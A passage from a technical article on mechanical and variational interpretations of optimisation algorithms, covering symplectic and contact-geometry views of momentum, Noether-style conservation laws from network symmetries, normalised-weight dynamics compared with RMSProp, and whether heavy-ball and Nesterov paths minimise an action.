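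In 2019, Muehlebach and Jordan instead attributed acceleration to friction that depends on the curvature, which is the factor 1 − ηλ in Nesterov's area calculation. They have also argued for symplectic schemes. The two ideas are compatible, since the first concerns the equation of motion and the second concerns how it is divided into steps.

*Acceleration via Symplectic Discretization of High-Resolution Differential Equations* (2019) applies a symplectic scheme to an equation that already contains the curvature-dependent friction, and obtains an accelerated method. On this view, the heavy ball fails because the equation it faithfully preserves lacks that friction. This is a convincing defence of symplectic schemes, but it attributes the acceleration to the friction.

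Bravetti and colleagues respond by widening the geometry. They add one more variable S, which accumulates the action along the path, and let the energy function H depend on it. The force on the particle then becomes

p′ = −∇ₓH − p ∂H/∂S.

A term γS in H gives the ordinary friction −γp, and more complicated dependence on S gives other kinds of friction. This framework, called contact geometry, includes the Bregman and conformal symplectic motions as special cases and has its own structure-preserving schemes. A larger family makes it easier to find a geometric description of a given method, so having one is weaker evidence about how fast the method is.

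Stability is still the best argument for keeping the mechanical structure. At β = 0.9, the heavy ball tolerates a learning rate nearly three times as large as Nesterov's method does. When curvature limits the learning rate, this can matter more than a better worst-case bound. Goujaud and colleagues' cycles are also worst cases, built for a particular tuning. The discrete energy law rules them out when η is below 2(1 − β)/L, but with strong momentum this condition allows only small learning rates.

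### Tests on neural networks

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the principle in *Conformal Symplectic Optimization for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, using networks that learn by trial and error from rewards, where training is often unstable. Their optimiser, RAD, treats each parameter as a separate relativistic particle with its own speed limit. The table compares RAD with other optimisers on simulated robots that learn to walk or run, giving the average total reward over five runs (higher is better).

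| Optimiser | Ant | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 5680 | 11770 | 4626 |
| Adam | 5633 | 11299 | 4388 |
| Heavy ball | 3993 | 2405 | 3803 |
| Leapfrog with friction | 2669 | 3310 | 3958 |
| Nesterov | 3634 | diverged | 3487 |
| Gradient descent | 1932 | diverged | diverged |

The two plain conformal symplectic methods, the heavy ball and the leapfrog, never diverged, while Nesterov's method and gradient descent did, which agrees with the stability argument. But both symplectic methods performed far worse than Adam, which is not symplectic, so on these tasks a separate step size for each parameter mattered much more than the symplectic structure.

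RAD beat Adam by 0.8 to 5.4 per cent on these three tasks, and by much more on four Atari video games, from 52 per cent on Space Invaders to 155 per cent on Seaquest. In a simulated driving task, a policy trained with RAD got a car through busy intersections 93.2 per cent of the time, against 89.5 per cent with Adam. Lyu and colleagues attribute RAD's stability to its symplectic structure.

Another possible cause is that RAD behaves like Adam with a learning rate that drops steeply late in training, which can stabilise training without any symplectic structure. RAD divides each parameter's averaged gradient by √(y + ζ), where y is a running average of the squared gradient. Adam is the special case in which ζ stays at a tiny constant, here 10⁻¹⁶, whereas RAD raises ζ from about that value to 1 during training. For a parameter with gradients of about 0.001, y is about 10⁻⁶, so ζ overtakes y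 about 63 per cent of the way through training, and by the end RAD's step is about a thousand times smaller than Adam's. The running average also weakens the mechanical interpretation, because y is not a function of the momentum and no kinetic energy reproduces the rule exactly.

For fairness, Lyu and colleagues used the same learning rate and other settings for every optimiser in these tests. But one learning rate rarely suits both Adam and the heavy ball, because Adam's steps barely depend on the size of the gradient, while the heavy ball's are proportional to it. The heavy ball and the leapfrog might score much better with their own tuning. Isolating the effect of the geometry would require tuning each method separately and giving Adam the same late drop in step size.

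## What does the model predict about training neural networks?

The mechanical model predicts how certain combinations of a network's weights change during training, such as the total length of the weights that feed one neuron. The predictions come from symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the loss unchanged. In ordinary mechanics, a continuous symmetry gives a quantity that stays constant, but in training the loss has symmetries that the kinetic energy lacks, so some of these quantities drift. The model gives their equations of motion. In networks with normalisation layers, the drift automatically lowers the effective learning rate.

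### Symmetries of the loss

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, describe three symmetries that come from a network's architecture and hold for any training data.

The last layer of a classifier computes a score zᵢ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities exp(zᵢ)/Σ exp(zⱼ). Adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. The loss therefore has a translation symmetry, meaning that it does not change when we add a constant to all the weights that connect one input of the layer to the classes.

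Batch normalisation subtracts the batch mean from a neuron's input and divides by the batch standard deviation. This creates a scaling symmetry, because multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number scales the input, mean and standard deviation by the same factor and leaves the normalised input unchanged.

A ReLU neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. This is called a rescaling symmetry, and the two-weight network with output ab also has it.

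Transformers, the networks behind language models, also have a rotation symmetry. Their attention heads compare words by taking inner products of "query" and "key" vectors, so rotating all queries and keys together has no effect.

Let X(x, s) be the transformed weights, with s = 0 for no change, and let q(x) be the velocity at which they start to move as s grows from 0. Since f(X(x, s)) is the same for every s, its derivative at s = 0 vanishes:

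∇f(x) · q(x) = 0.

The gradient has no component along a symmetry, and this is true of every mini-batch gradient as well.

### Noether's theorem with friction

Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that a symmetry of the whole Lagrangian gives a conserved quantity. As s grows from 0, the Lagrangian changes at the rate

∂ℒ/∂x · q + ∂ℒ/∂x′ · q′,

where q′ is the time derivative of q along the path. The Euler–Lagrange equation replaces ∂ℒ/∂x with d/dt ∂ℒ/∂x′, and the sum becomes d/dt (∂ℒ/∂x′ · q). If the transformation leaves the Lagrangian unchanged, this is zero, so ∂ℒ/∂x′ · q stays constant. Physicists call it the Noether charge.

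For a particle with friction, the charge is exp(μt/m) m x′ · q. If this charge is constant, then x′ · q, the part of the motion along the symmetry, decays as exp(−μt/m).

The loss has all four symmetries, but the Lagrangian also contains the kinetic energy ½m|x′|². For each symmetry, q is constant or linear in x, so q′ = Jx′ for a constant matrix J, and the kinetic energy changes under the symmetry at the rate m x′ · Jx′. For a translation, J is zero. For a rotation, J is antisymmetric (Jᵀ = −J), so x′ · Jx′ is zero for every velocity. For scaling, q = x and J is the identity, so the rate is m|x′|², which is positive whenever the particle moves. For rescaling, the rate is m(|x₁′|² − |x₂′|²), where x₁ is the incoming weights and x₂ the outgoing weights.

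Tanaka and Kunin call this mismatch between loss and kinetic energy "kinetic symmetry breaking". To demonstrate it, they trained VGG-11, an image network with batch normalisation after every convolutional layer, from a standard starting point and again with rescaled filters (a filter is the weight vector of one convolutional neuron). The two runs began with the same loss and then separated. The scaling symmetry explains the difference. Without weight decay, multiplying a normalised neuron's weights by c has the same effect on the network's outputs as dividing their learning rate by c².

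The broken symmetry gives the charge an equation of motion. Noether's identity now reads

d/dt [exp(μt/m) m x′ · q] = exp(μt/m) m x′ · q′,

and dividing by the exponential and by m leaves

m d/dt (x′ · q) + μ x′ · q = m x′ · q′.

Tanaka and Kunin call this Noether's learning dynamics. Their general version covers the whole Bregman family and has an extra term for non-Euclidean distances.

The heavy-ball method obeys an exact discrete counterpart at any learning rate. With d(k) = x(k) − x(k−1), the update rule is d(k+1) = βd(k) − η∇f(x(k)). Taking the product with q(x(k)) removes the gradient and leaves

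d(k+1) · q(x(k)) = β [d(k) · q(x(k−1)) + d(k) · Jd(k)].

For translations and rotations the last term is zero, so the motion along the symmetry is multiplied by exactly β at each step and stays at zero if the run starts from rest.

### Conservation laws without mass

When the mass tends to zero at fixed friction, Noether's learning dynamics reduces to x′ · q = 0, which gives the conservation laws of gradient flow. For a translation, the sum of the affected weights is constant. For scaling, x′ · x = 0 means that |x|² is constant, and for rescaling, |x₁|² − |x₂|² is constant. For a rotation, x′ · Jx = 0 rules out rotational motion but does not keep any function of the weights constant.

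| Symmetry | Where it occurs | Gradient flow conserves | With mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| translation | before a softmax | the sum of the weights | the sum's velocity decays |
| scaling | before a normalisation layer | the squared length | the squared length drifts |
| rescaling | around a ReLU neuron | incoming minus outgoing squared length | the difference drifts |
| rotation | inside an attention head | nothing | angular momentum decays |

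The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists as an open question whether all conserved quantities come from known symmetries. In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) show that every conservation law of gradient flow generates a symmetry of the loss, at least locally. Not every symmetry gives a conservation law, because its generator q must be the gradient of some function. In their example, a network that multiplies its input by two 2 × 2 matrices in turn has four independent symmetries but only three conservation laws, since the rotation does not give one.

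Momentum reverses this pattern. *Keep the Momentum* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2024) counts the conservation laws that hold for every dataset. A two-layer linear network with n hidden units has n(n+1)/2 laws under gradient flow. Under momentum it has n(n−1)/2 if n is small enough, and these are the angular momenta of the rotations. For n = 2, the counts are 3 and 1. A two-layer ReLU network has n laws under gradient flow and none under momentum. Gradient flow is therefore a poor guide to which laws hold exactly under momentum, although its laws break only slowly when the particle's mass is small.

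### The length of normalised weights

Let r = |x| be the length of the weight vector of a normalised neuron. Because the gradient is at a right angle to x, the old weights and the gradient-descent step are the two short sides of a right triangle. By Pythagoras,

r²(k+1) = r²(k) + η²|∇f(x(k))|².

This is exact at any learning rate, with or without mini-batches. Gradient flow keeps r constant, so all of the growth in r comes from finite steps.

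Noether's learning dynamics gives the same growth. With q = x, the product x′ · x is half the rate of change of r², and the equation becomes

m(r²)″ + μ(r²)′ = 2m|x′|².

For gradient descent, the mass is η/2 and the friction is 1. To lowest order x′ is −∇f, so r² grows at rate η|∇f|², or by η²|∇f|² per step, in agreement with Pythagoras' theorem. In mechanical terms, no force pulls the particle towards the origin, so its sideways motion carries it outwards.

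The length r of x sets the effective learning rate. The loss depends only on the direction x̂ = x/r, so its gradient at x is 1/r times the gradient at x̂. A step of a given size turns x by an angle proportional to 1/r. The direction therefore moves as if the learning rate were η/r². The curvature of the loss also falls as 1/r².

One example is the loss f(x) = x₂²/(2|x|²), which depends only on direction and is zero when x₂ = 0. At (1, 1), the loss is 0.25 and the gradient is (−¼, ¼). The minima at this distance from the origin have curvature λ = ½, so with a learning rate of η = 20, ηλ is 10, five times the stability limit on a fixed quadratic. The first step of gradient descent goes to (6, −4), which overshoots but raises |x|² from 2 to 52. The minima at the new distance have curvature 1/52, so ηλ is only 0.38. The loss falls to 0.154 after this step and 0.080 after the next.

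Weight decay with strength ω pulls the weights back towards the origin and adds −2ωr² to the right-hand side. When the outward drift and the pull balance, 2m|x′|² equals 2ωr², and the weights turn by an angle of about

√(2ηω/(1+β))

at each step. For η = 0.1, β = 0.9 and ω = 10⁻⁴, this is 0.19 degrees, whatever the data and the size of the gradients. Tanaka and Kunin note that earlier discrete-time work had already reached this result.

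### How close is the analogy with RMSProp?

To solve for r², Tanaka and Kunin replace the velocity x′ by its terminal value −∇f(x)/μ and drop the inertial term m(r²)″. Multiplying the remaining equation by 2r²/μ gives a linear equation for r⁴:

(r⁴)′ = −(4ω/μ) r⁴ + (4m/μ³)|∇f(x̂)|².

Its solution is

r⁴(t) = exp(−4ωt/μ) r⁴(0) + (4m/μ³) ∫ exp(−4ω(t−τ)/μ) |∇f(x̂(τ))|² dτ,

with the integral running from 0 to t. So r⁴ is a running total of squared gradients in which weight decay fades the old ones.

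RMSProp, in the form that Tanaka and Kunin use, divides the gradient by √G, where G is a running average updated by G(k+1) = ρG(k) + (1−ρ)|∇f(x(k))|². In continuous time, G has the same formula as r⁴ with different constants. Normalisation divides the gradient by r², the square root of r⁴, so it acts on the direction x̂ much as RMSProp acts on x. Matching the rates at which past gradients fade from G and r⁴ gives ρ = 1 − 4ηω/(1−β). For the settings above, ρ is 0.9996, so G averages over roughly the last 2,500 steps. Without weight decay, past gradients don't fade, as in the older optimiser AdaGrad.

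Tanaka and Kunin call the analogy exact, but it is a match between two approximate formulas. According to their supplement, the equation for the direction,

m x̂″ + μ x̂′ = −∇f(x̂)/r²,

omits a term 2m(r′/r)x̂′ because r′ is itself small when η and ω are small. It also omits the force −m|x̂′|²x̂ that keeps x̂ on the unit sphere. That force is of the same order as m x̂″, but it does not affect the motion along the sphere.

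The formula for r⁴ without weight decay or momentum can be checked using Pythagoras' theorem. If a step has length zr, the exact increase in r⁴ is r⁴(2z² + z⁴), and the formula keeps only the 2z² term. For z = 0.1, it underestimates the increase by about 0.5%. In the first step of the example with η = 20, z is 5, and the formula gives r² of about 14 instead of 52. It therefore describes steady training well but recovery from a very large step badly.

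The constants also differ, so r² equals √G only up to a factor that rescales the learning rate. More importantly, RMSProp in practice keeps a separate average for every weight, while a normalised filter has a single length r. So normalisation can slow a whole filter down but cannot give its weights separate step sizes. Separate step sizes seem to matter a lot in some settings, such as Lyu and colleagues' simulated robot tasks.

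### What the factor of 1,900 means

The coefficient of the integral, 4m/μ³, equals 2η(1+β)/(1−β)³. Momentum multiplies it by (1+β)/(1−β)³, which is 1,900 for β = 0.9, and Tanaka and Kunin conclude that momentum amplifies the adaptive effect 1,900-fold. But this factor multiplies r⁴, and the learning rate depends on r², which is larger by a factor of √1,900, or about 44, if the starting length no longer matters.

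Much of this comes from momentum's larger steps. At β = 0.9 the heavy-ball method moves about as far as gradient descent with a learning rate of 10η, which adds 100 times as much to r⁴ per step as a learning rate of η. Momentum itself contributes the remaining factor of 19, or 4.4 in r².

These figures assume that the gradient changes little over about ten steps. If successive gradients are unrelated, as when mini-batch noise dominates, the exact discrete equation gives a factor of 1/(1−β)² instead of (1+β)/(1−β)³. For β = 0.9 this factor is 100, the same as for gradient descent with learning rate 10η, so momentum adds no amplification of its own.

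### Freezing the length

Tanaka and Kunin tested the effect by training VGG-11 on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. They let the filters change length in one set of runs. In the other, they rescaled every filter to its initial length after each step, so only its direction could change.

With a constant learning rate of about 0.001, the free and frozen networks had almost the same loss curves and test accuracy. At about 0.03, the free networks did better. They also did better with momentum near 0.9 and with weight decay. All three results fit the theory, in which the drift of r² needs a finite learning rate, grows with momentum, and keeps responding to new gradients only if weight decay reduces the influence of old ones.

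The experiment shows that a changing filter length helps, but it does not test the RMSProp formula. A growing length also works like a learning-rate schedule that starts high and falls, and a frozen network with a well-chosen schedule might perform as well. The momentum comparison has a similar problem, because raising β at a fixed η also raises the effective learning rate. Tanaka and Kunin suggest that adaptive optimisers may offer less in networks with normalisation layers, provided the user tunes momentum and the other settings. Their experiments do not include an adaptive optimiser, so this remains a hypothesis.

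### Measurements on VGG-16

Kunin and colleagues had earlier tracked all three kinds of weight combination in VGG-16, a larger network of the same family, also on Tiny ImageNet. They used η = 0.1, batches of 256 images and 100 passes through the data. Their theory is gradient flow with weight decay and the η/4 penalty on the squared gradient, which to first order in η is equivalent to giving gradient descent a mass. It predicts

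- for a column of weights before the softmax, a sum that decays as exp(−ωt);
- for a normalised filter, r²(t) = exp(−2ωt) r²(0) + η ∫ exp(−2ω(t−τ))|∇f(x(τ))|² dτ;
- for neighbouring ReLU layers, the same formula with differences of squared lengths and of squared gradients.

The measured curves follow the predictions almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence for the squared lengths than for the column sum, because the formulas for the squared lengths use gradients measured during the run. Without weight decay, the formula for r² is Pythagoras' theorem summed over the steps, so it has to hold. The column sum is a real forecast because its formula needs only the starting weights and ω.

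The clearest sign of inertia also comes from the column sum. The loss is flat in this direction, so weight decay alone supplies the force, and the sum should move like a mass on a spring with friction:

mS″ + μS′ + ωS = 0.

With η = 0.1 and ω = 0.005, the sum should decay smoothly at β = 0.9 and oscillate at β = 0.99, with a period of about 290 steps. Kunin and colleagues observed smooth decay at β = 0 and 0.9, and at β = 0.99 they observed the oscillation, which gradient flow cannot produce here.

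In VGG-16 with batch normalisation, the theory covers 12,751 weight combinations, a tiny part of a network with millions of weights. These include the length of each filter but not its direction, which determines what the filter detects.

### The balance between layers

For the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², gradient flow conserves the imbalance B = a² − b². Gradient descent changes it by an exact factor at each step:

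B(k+1) = B(k) [1 − η²(ab − 1)²].

Unless the steps are very large, the imbalance can therefore only shrink. Starting from (2, 0), where B = 4, training ends with B = 3.94 for η = 0.1 and B = 3.63 for η = 0.3. The largest curvature at the minimum is √(B² + 4), so a smaller imbalance means a flatter minimum. The broken rescaling symmetry and Barrett and Dherin's penalty both describe this same effect.

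In larger ReLU networks, the imbalance between consecutive layers, measured as the difference in their squared lengths, can grow as well as shrink. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (Medeiros, 2026) shows that each step changes it by exactly η² times the difference in the layers' squared gradients, where η is the learning rate. In experiments on small networks, the total drift over a run scaled as η^1.1 to η^1.6, depending on the architecture, loss function and width. The exponent is below 2 because a higher learning rate makes the error, and therefore the gradients, die out sooner. Directions that have not converged contribute in proportion to η², and converged ones in proportion to η.

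This reconciles Medeiros's exponents with the cleaner η² scaling that Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré found in *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025). They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 steps, ten times at each of several learning rates between 0.001 and 0.005, without momentum or weight decay. The relative change in the conserved quantity scaled as η², as their bound predicts. Most directions are still far from converged after so short a run.

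Marcotte and colleagues also derived the conservation laws for modern architectures under gradient flow. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, leave the block's laws unchanged because they do not change the gradient of the output with respect to the block's weights. An attention layer with one head conserves QQᵀ − KKᵀ, where Q and K are its query and key matrices, and a matching difference for its value and output matrices. With weight decay, the laws hold for the weights multiplied by an exponentially growing factor, so the imbalances decay to zero, as they did in the VGG-16 runs with strong weight decay. Their transformer analysis leaves out normalisation layers.

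Nguyen and Montúfar proved that the corresponding list of conservation laws is complete for multi-head attention, including the grouped-query version, in which heads share keys and values. In a language model trained with small batches at a constant learning rate, they found that the laws held approximately while the model learned, but held less well for some groups of weights in long runs. Mini-batch noise can also add a systematic drift, which *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) relates to how the total noise changes along the symmetry.

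The laws break most visibly at the edge of stability, where the sharpness reaches 2/η and the iterates bounce. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) studies the two-weight network using the central flow, the averaged path of the bouncing iterates. The imbalance shrinks while the iterates bounce and stays constant once they stop, usually before it reaches zero. A stable end point needs a sharpness of at most 2/η, so for a target output of 1 the final imbalance is at most 2√(1/η² − 1), or 3.46 for η = 0.5. In the paper's simulations, gradient descent and the central flow both stopped following the gradient-flow law once the bouncing began, and the drift at that moment agreed with the formula. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) analyses the discrete steps and also finds that oscillations reduce the imbalance and move the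 weights towards flatter minima.

Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis extend the calculation to matrix factorisation and two-layer ReLU networks. If only one eigenvalue of the Hessian is at the threshold, the bounces at a given point can break at most one combination of the laws, though they can break more with more eigenvalues there. The two researchers have not yet counted how many laws hold throughout a run.

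### Angular momentum in transformers

Rotations behave differently, because they leave the kinetic energy unchanged. An optimiser with mass therefore has an angular momentum for each rotation of an attention head, which is conserved unless friction makes it decay. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) finds the same difference in another description of training. There, the effective potential can break a continuous symmetry only through the symmetric part of the matrix J that generates the symmetry, and that part is zero for a rotation.

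*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) explains why Energy Conserving Descent, the family of frictionless optimisers that grew out of De Luca and Silverstein's work, had trained transformers poorly. The optimiser's total energy is fixed, so any energy in rotations that do not affect the loss is unavailable for reducing it. A run starts with its velocity along the gradient and so has no angular momentum, but the random changes of direction needed for exploration create some. In the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, these rotations account for 580,608 directions, about 0.5 per cent of the total.

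To remedy this, Silverstein and colleagues broke the symmetry in the loss by adding fixed random vectors to the queries and values, which gave each head a preferred direction. They then trained GPT-2 with AdamW, SOAP (another adaptive optimiser), stochastic gradient descent with momentum, and Energy Conserving Descent. The change helped the simpler optimisers substantially, and Energy Conserving Descent became competitive with SOAP in validation loss and on tests of logical reasoning.

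This is a rare case in which the mechanical model led to a successful change in a network's design, but it is less clear why the change worked. The added query vector also gives each attention head a new way to amplify or suppress whole classes of words, and heavier use of it was associated with better reasoning scores for all the optimisers, including those with friction. Some of the gain may therefore come from the more flexible heads, and would appear even if angular momentum had never been an obstacle.

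## Does an optimiser follow a path of least action?

An optimiser does not generally follow a path of least action. The Euler–Lagrange equation only makes the action stationary, and a stationary path can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle, where some changes to the path raise the action and others lower it. On a quadratic loss, the heavy-ball method's path can be any of the three, depending on the curvature and the length of the run. In some other theories, learning does minimise an accumulated cost, but those theories reverse the sign of the loss in the Lagrangian.

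The phrase "least action" is misleading, because an optimiser's path need only make the action stationary. In a 2018 paper for the International Congress of Mathematicians, Michael Jordan described the solution as "the path that optimizes the time-integrated Bregman Lagrangian". In *Rethinking the Variational Interpretation of Nesterov's Accelerated Method*, Zhang, Orvieto and Daneshmand call this inaccurate and cite a standard textbook by Gelfand and Fomin, which replaces "least" with "stationary" because even a pendulum need not minimise its action. In October 2026, Vafaii and colleagues still wrote that physical systems evolve to extremise the action, although their derivation needs only a stationary one.

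### The constant-friction valley

The type of a stationary path depends on the second-order change in the action. Take a particle with mass 1 and friction μ on the loss ½λx². Its action from time 0 to T is

S = ∫ exp(μt)(½x′² − ½λx²) dt.

Replace x by x + w, where w vanishes at both ends. The terms linear in w cancel because x solves the Euler–Lagrange equation, and the action changes by exactly

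Q = ½ ∫ exp(μt)(w′² − λw²) dt.

Q does not depend on the path x, so all solutions over the same interval are of the same type. The first term in Q raises the action when the path bends. The second lowers it on a convex loss, because a displacement to either side raises the loss to second order and the action subtracts the loss. Convexity, which the convergence proofs rely on, therefore works against the path minimising the action.

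To remove the exponential, write w = exp(−μt/2)v. Then exp(μt)w′² equals v′² − μvv′ + ¼μ²v², and the middle term integrates to zero because v vanishes at the ends. What remains is

Q = ½ ∫ (v′² − ω²v²) dt, with ω² = λ − μ²/4.

If λ is at most μ²/4, then ω² is zero or negative and Q is positive for every change, so the path minimises the action over any length of time. Under the same condition, the particle approaches the minimum without oscillating.

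If λ is larger, write v as a sum of sine waves aₙ sin(nπt/T). The integral becomes

Q = (T/4) Σ aₙ²(n²π²/T² − ω²).

Every term is positive when T is below π/ω, which equals 2π/√(4λ − μ²). For longer T, the slowest sine wave lowers the action while the fast ones still raise it, so the path is a saddle point.

The time π/ω is half a period of the oscillation. A particle released from rest first stops at this time, on the far side of the valley. Its path minimises the action until then, but no longer does so once the particle turns back.

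With several parameters, the largest curvature L sets the limit. Zhang and colleagues obtain the same limit from Jacobi's theory of conjugate points. Jacobi's equation is the Euler–Lagrange equation of Q, and a conjugate point is a later time at which a nonzero solution of that equation that started at zero returns to zero. A path stops being a minimum once its interval contains a conjugate point.

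Accelerated methods have far too little friction to meet this condition. For a strongly convex loss with constant σ, they use friction 2√σ. If L = 10,000σ and η = 1/L, the path minimises the action for only about three steps. Minimising it at all times would require friction of 2√L, which is a hundred times higher. The particle would then move much more slowly, needing about 20,000 steps to shrink its distance to the minimum by a factor of e along the shallowest direction, compared with 100 steps for the accelerated motion.

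### The same test for discrete steps

The test carries over to the heavy-ball method's discrete action, whose weights grow as β^(−k), without any assumption that η is small. Over N steps with fixed ends, set w(k) = β^(k/2)v(k) and split v into waves sin(nπk/N). Each wave changes the action by a positive multiple of

1 + β − ηλ − 2√β cos(nπ/N), for n from 1 to N − 1.

For β = 0.9 this gives:

| ηλ | Angle the swing turns per step | Type of the action |
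|---|---|---|
| below 0.0026 | no oscillation | minimum over any number of steps |
| 0.01 | 5.1° | minimum up to 35 steps, then a saddle |
| 0.1 | 18.4° | minimum up to 9 steps, then a saddle |
| 1 | 61.7° | minimum up to 2 steps, then a saddle |
| above 3.8 | run diverges | maximum over any number of steps |

At ηλ = 0.1, the run that starts at rest from x = 1 is farthest past the loss minimum at step 9, so the action again stops being minimal when the particle turns back. Above ηλ = 1.9, moving any single iterate while holding the others fixed already lowers the action, and if the run diverges, its path maximises the action.

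This matters for neural networks because heavy-ball training at the edge of stability keeps ηλ near its stability limit, which is 3.8 for β = 0.9. To the extent that the loss is locally quadratic, such a run does not minimise the action even over two steps.

### Nesterov's path

For the friction 3/t, the second-order change on the loss ½λx² is

Q = ½ ∫ t³(w′² − λw²) dt.

Jacobi's equation is now w″ + (3/t)w′ + λw = 0, which is Nesterov's own equation, and its solutions are Bessel functions. Zhang and colleagues also give a more direct argument. They take a triangular bump of height 1 that rises and falls over a time ε on each side of its centre. Far from t = 0, the weight t³ is nearly constant across the bump, and Q is proportional to

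1/ε − λε/3.

A narrow bump raises the action because it is steep, while a wide one lowers it because it keeps the particle displaced for longer. The change in action switches sign at ε = √(3/λ) in this case, and at up to √(10/λ) for bumps close to t = 0. Any interval longer than 2√(10/L) = √(40/L) therefore has room for a bump that lowers the action, so Nesterov's path is a saddle there.

The bound √(40/L), about 6.3/√L, is sufficient but not exact. The zeros of the Bessel functions show that the path changes from a minimum of the action to a saddle at an interval length between 3.14/√L and 3.83/√L, depending on when the interval starts. At the usual learning rate η = 1/L, this is about four steps, so minimal action explains little of the method's convergence over hundreds of steps.

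Beyond the threshold, no other path minimises the action either. Multiplying the bump by c multiplies its negative contribution to the action by c², so the action falls without limit as c grows. Nesterov's path still does not have the lowest action if paths may end anywhere in a small ball around the minimiser. If it did, it would also have the lowest action among paths with its own end point, but it is only a saddle point among those.

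With one parameter, a run that starts near t = 0 has its first conjugate point when the particle first reaches the minimum, at t = 3.83/√λ, so Nesterov's path does minimise the action until then. With several parameters, the steep coordinates reach zero first, and the particle generally never passes exactly through the minimum.

Zhang and colleagues expect a second exception for losses such as x⁴, whose curvature vanishes at the minimum, but they have not proved it. They also suggest that a different Lagrangian for the same equation might give the action a true minimum. Their example adds the total time derivative of some function F(x, t) to the Lagrangian. On its own, this cannot turn a saddle point into a minimum, because it changes the action of every path between the same two endpoints by the same amount, the difference in F between them.

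Noether's theorem needs only a stationary action, so none of this affects the predictions about symmetries in neural networks.

### An optimiser knows only its start

The action principle also differs from training because it fixes the end of the path in advance. An optimiser starts from a given point with a given velocity, usually zero, and the run determines the end point. The principle therefore describes a run only after it has finished, when the end point is known.

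Even a known end point may not determine the path. In the constant-friction valley, all solutions that start at the same point reach the same place after time π/ω, whatever their starting velocities.

Leaving the endpoint free is worse, because the path of least action can then lead uphill. For a frictionless particle that starts at x = 1 on the loss ½x² and moves for one unit of time, the action can be stationary only if the final momentum is zero, and the path of least action is x(t) = cos(1 − t)/cos(1). The particle starts uphill at a speed of 1.56 and ends at x = 1.85, where the loss is more than three times its initial value.

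| Path | Action | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| climbing, x = cos(1 − t)/cos(1) | −0.78 | 1.71 |
| standing still, x = 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| descending, x = exp(−t) | 0 | 0.07 |

The action is kinetic energy minus loss, summed along the path, so when the end point is free, moving to regions of high loss lowers the action. Mechanics problems normally fix the end point, which hides this effect. A learner whose whole path minimised the mechanical action would move towards higher loss.

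### Adding the loss instead of subtracting it

A sensible objective for a learner to minimise has to add the loss to a penalty for moving. The simplest example is the one-step problem that gradient descent solves, which adds the squared distance moved to the loss that the gradient predicts. Its solution is a true minimum and needs no fixed end point, but the problem uses only a linear approximation of the loss at x.

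*Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (Vastola, Gershman and Rajan, 2025) derives other optimisers from better approximations of the loss. Including the Hessian H gives the step −(I/η + H)⁻¹∇f(x), a damped form of Newton's method that, for very large η, goes straight to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation. On the loss ½λx² with ηλ = 4, the step based on the linear approximation multiplies x by −3 each time and diverges, while the step with the Hessian multiplies it by 0.2.

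Vastola and colleagues then plan over the whole future at once. Their learner knows its starting point and chooses the path that minimises

J = ∫ exp(−γt)(|x′|²/(2η) + κf(x)) dt

from t = 0 onwards. Here κ > 0 sets the weight of the loss and γ ≥ 0 is a discount rate, which makes distant costs count less. The integrand has the form of a Lagrangian, and the Euler–Lagrange equation gives

x″ − γx′ = ηκ∇f(x).

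Compared with a particle with friction, the force and the γ term have both changed sign. The force pushes towards higher loss, so the potential energy is −κf, and the γ term speeds the particle up instead of slowing it down. A minimum of the loss is therefore a maximum of the potential energy. The optimal path climbs to this maximum and comes to rest there, which requires exactly the right starting velocity.

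Vastola and colleagues say this sign is the main difference between their theory and the Bregman Lagrangian of Wibisono and colleagues. If the loss is convex, J is also convex, and any stationary path that meets the end condition minimises it. For other losses, a stationary path may be a poor one.

### Planning on a quadratic loss

On f(x) = ½λx², the equation becomes x″ − γx′ = ηκλx. Trying x = exp(rt) gives r² − γr − ηκλ = 0, with the solutions

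r = γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 + ηκλ).

One is positive and the other negative. The growing solution contributes a cost that increases as exp(2√(γ²/4 + ηκλ) t) even after discounting, so any amount of it makes J infinite. The optimal path is therefore

x(t) = x₀ exp(−[√(γ²/4 + ηκλ) − γ/2] t).

The minimisation thus replaces the starting velocity as the second piece of information needed to determine the path. The path cannot be found by choosing a velocity and stepping forward, because errors grow. With γ = 0 and ηκλ = 1, the correct starting velocity from x = 1 is −1. A starting velocity of −0.99 puts the particle at about x = 110 after ten units of time.

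When γ is large, √(γ²/4 + ηκλ) − γ/2 is close to ηκλ/γ, and the path follows

x′ = −(ηκ/γ)∇f(x).

This is gradient flow, and taking it in steps of length Δt gives gradient descent with the learning rate ηκΔt/γ. A learner that heavily discounts the future follows the gradient. Without discounting, the rate is √(ηκλ), so it depends less on the curvature. The table shows the rates for ηκ = 1:

| Discount rate γ | Rate for λ = 1 | Rate for λ = 4 | Ratio |
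|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.56 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.385 | 3.9 |

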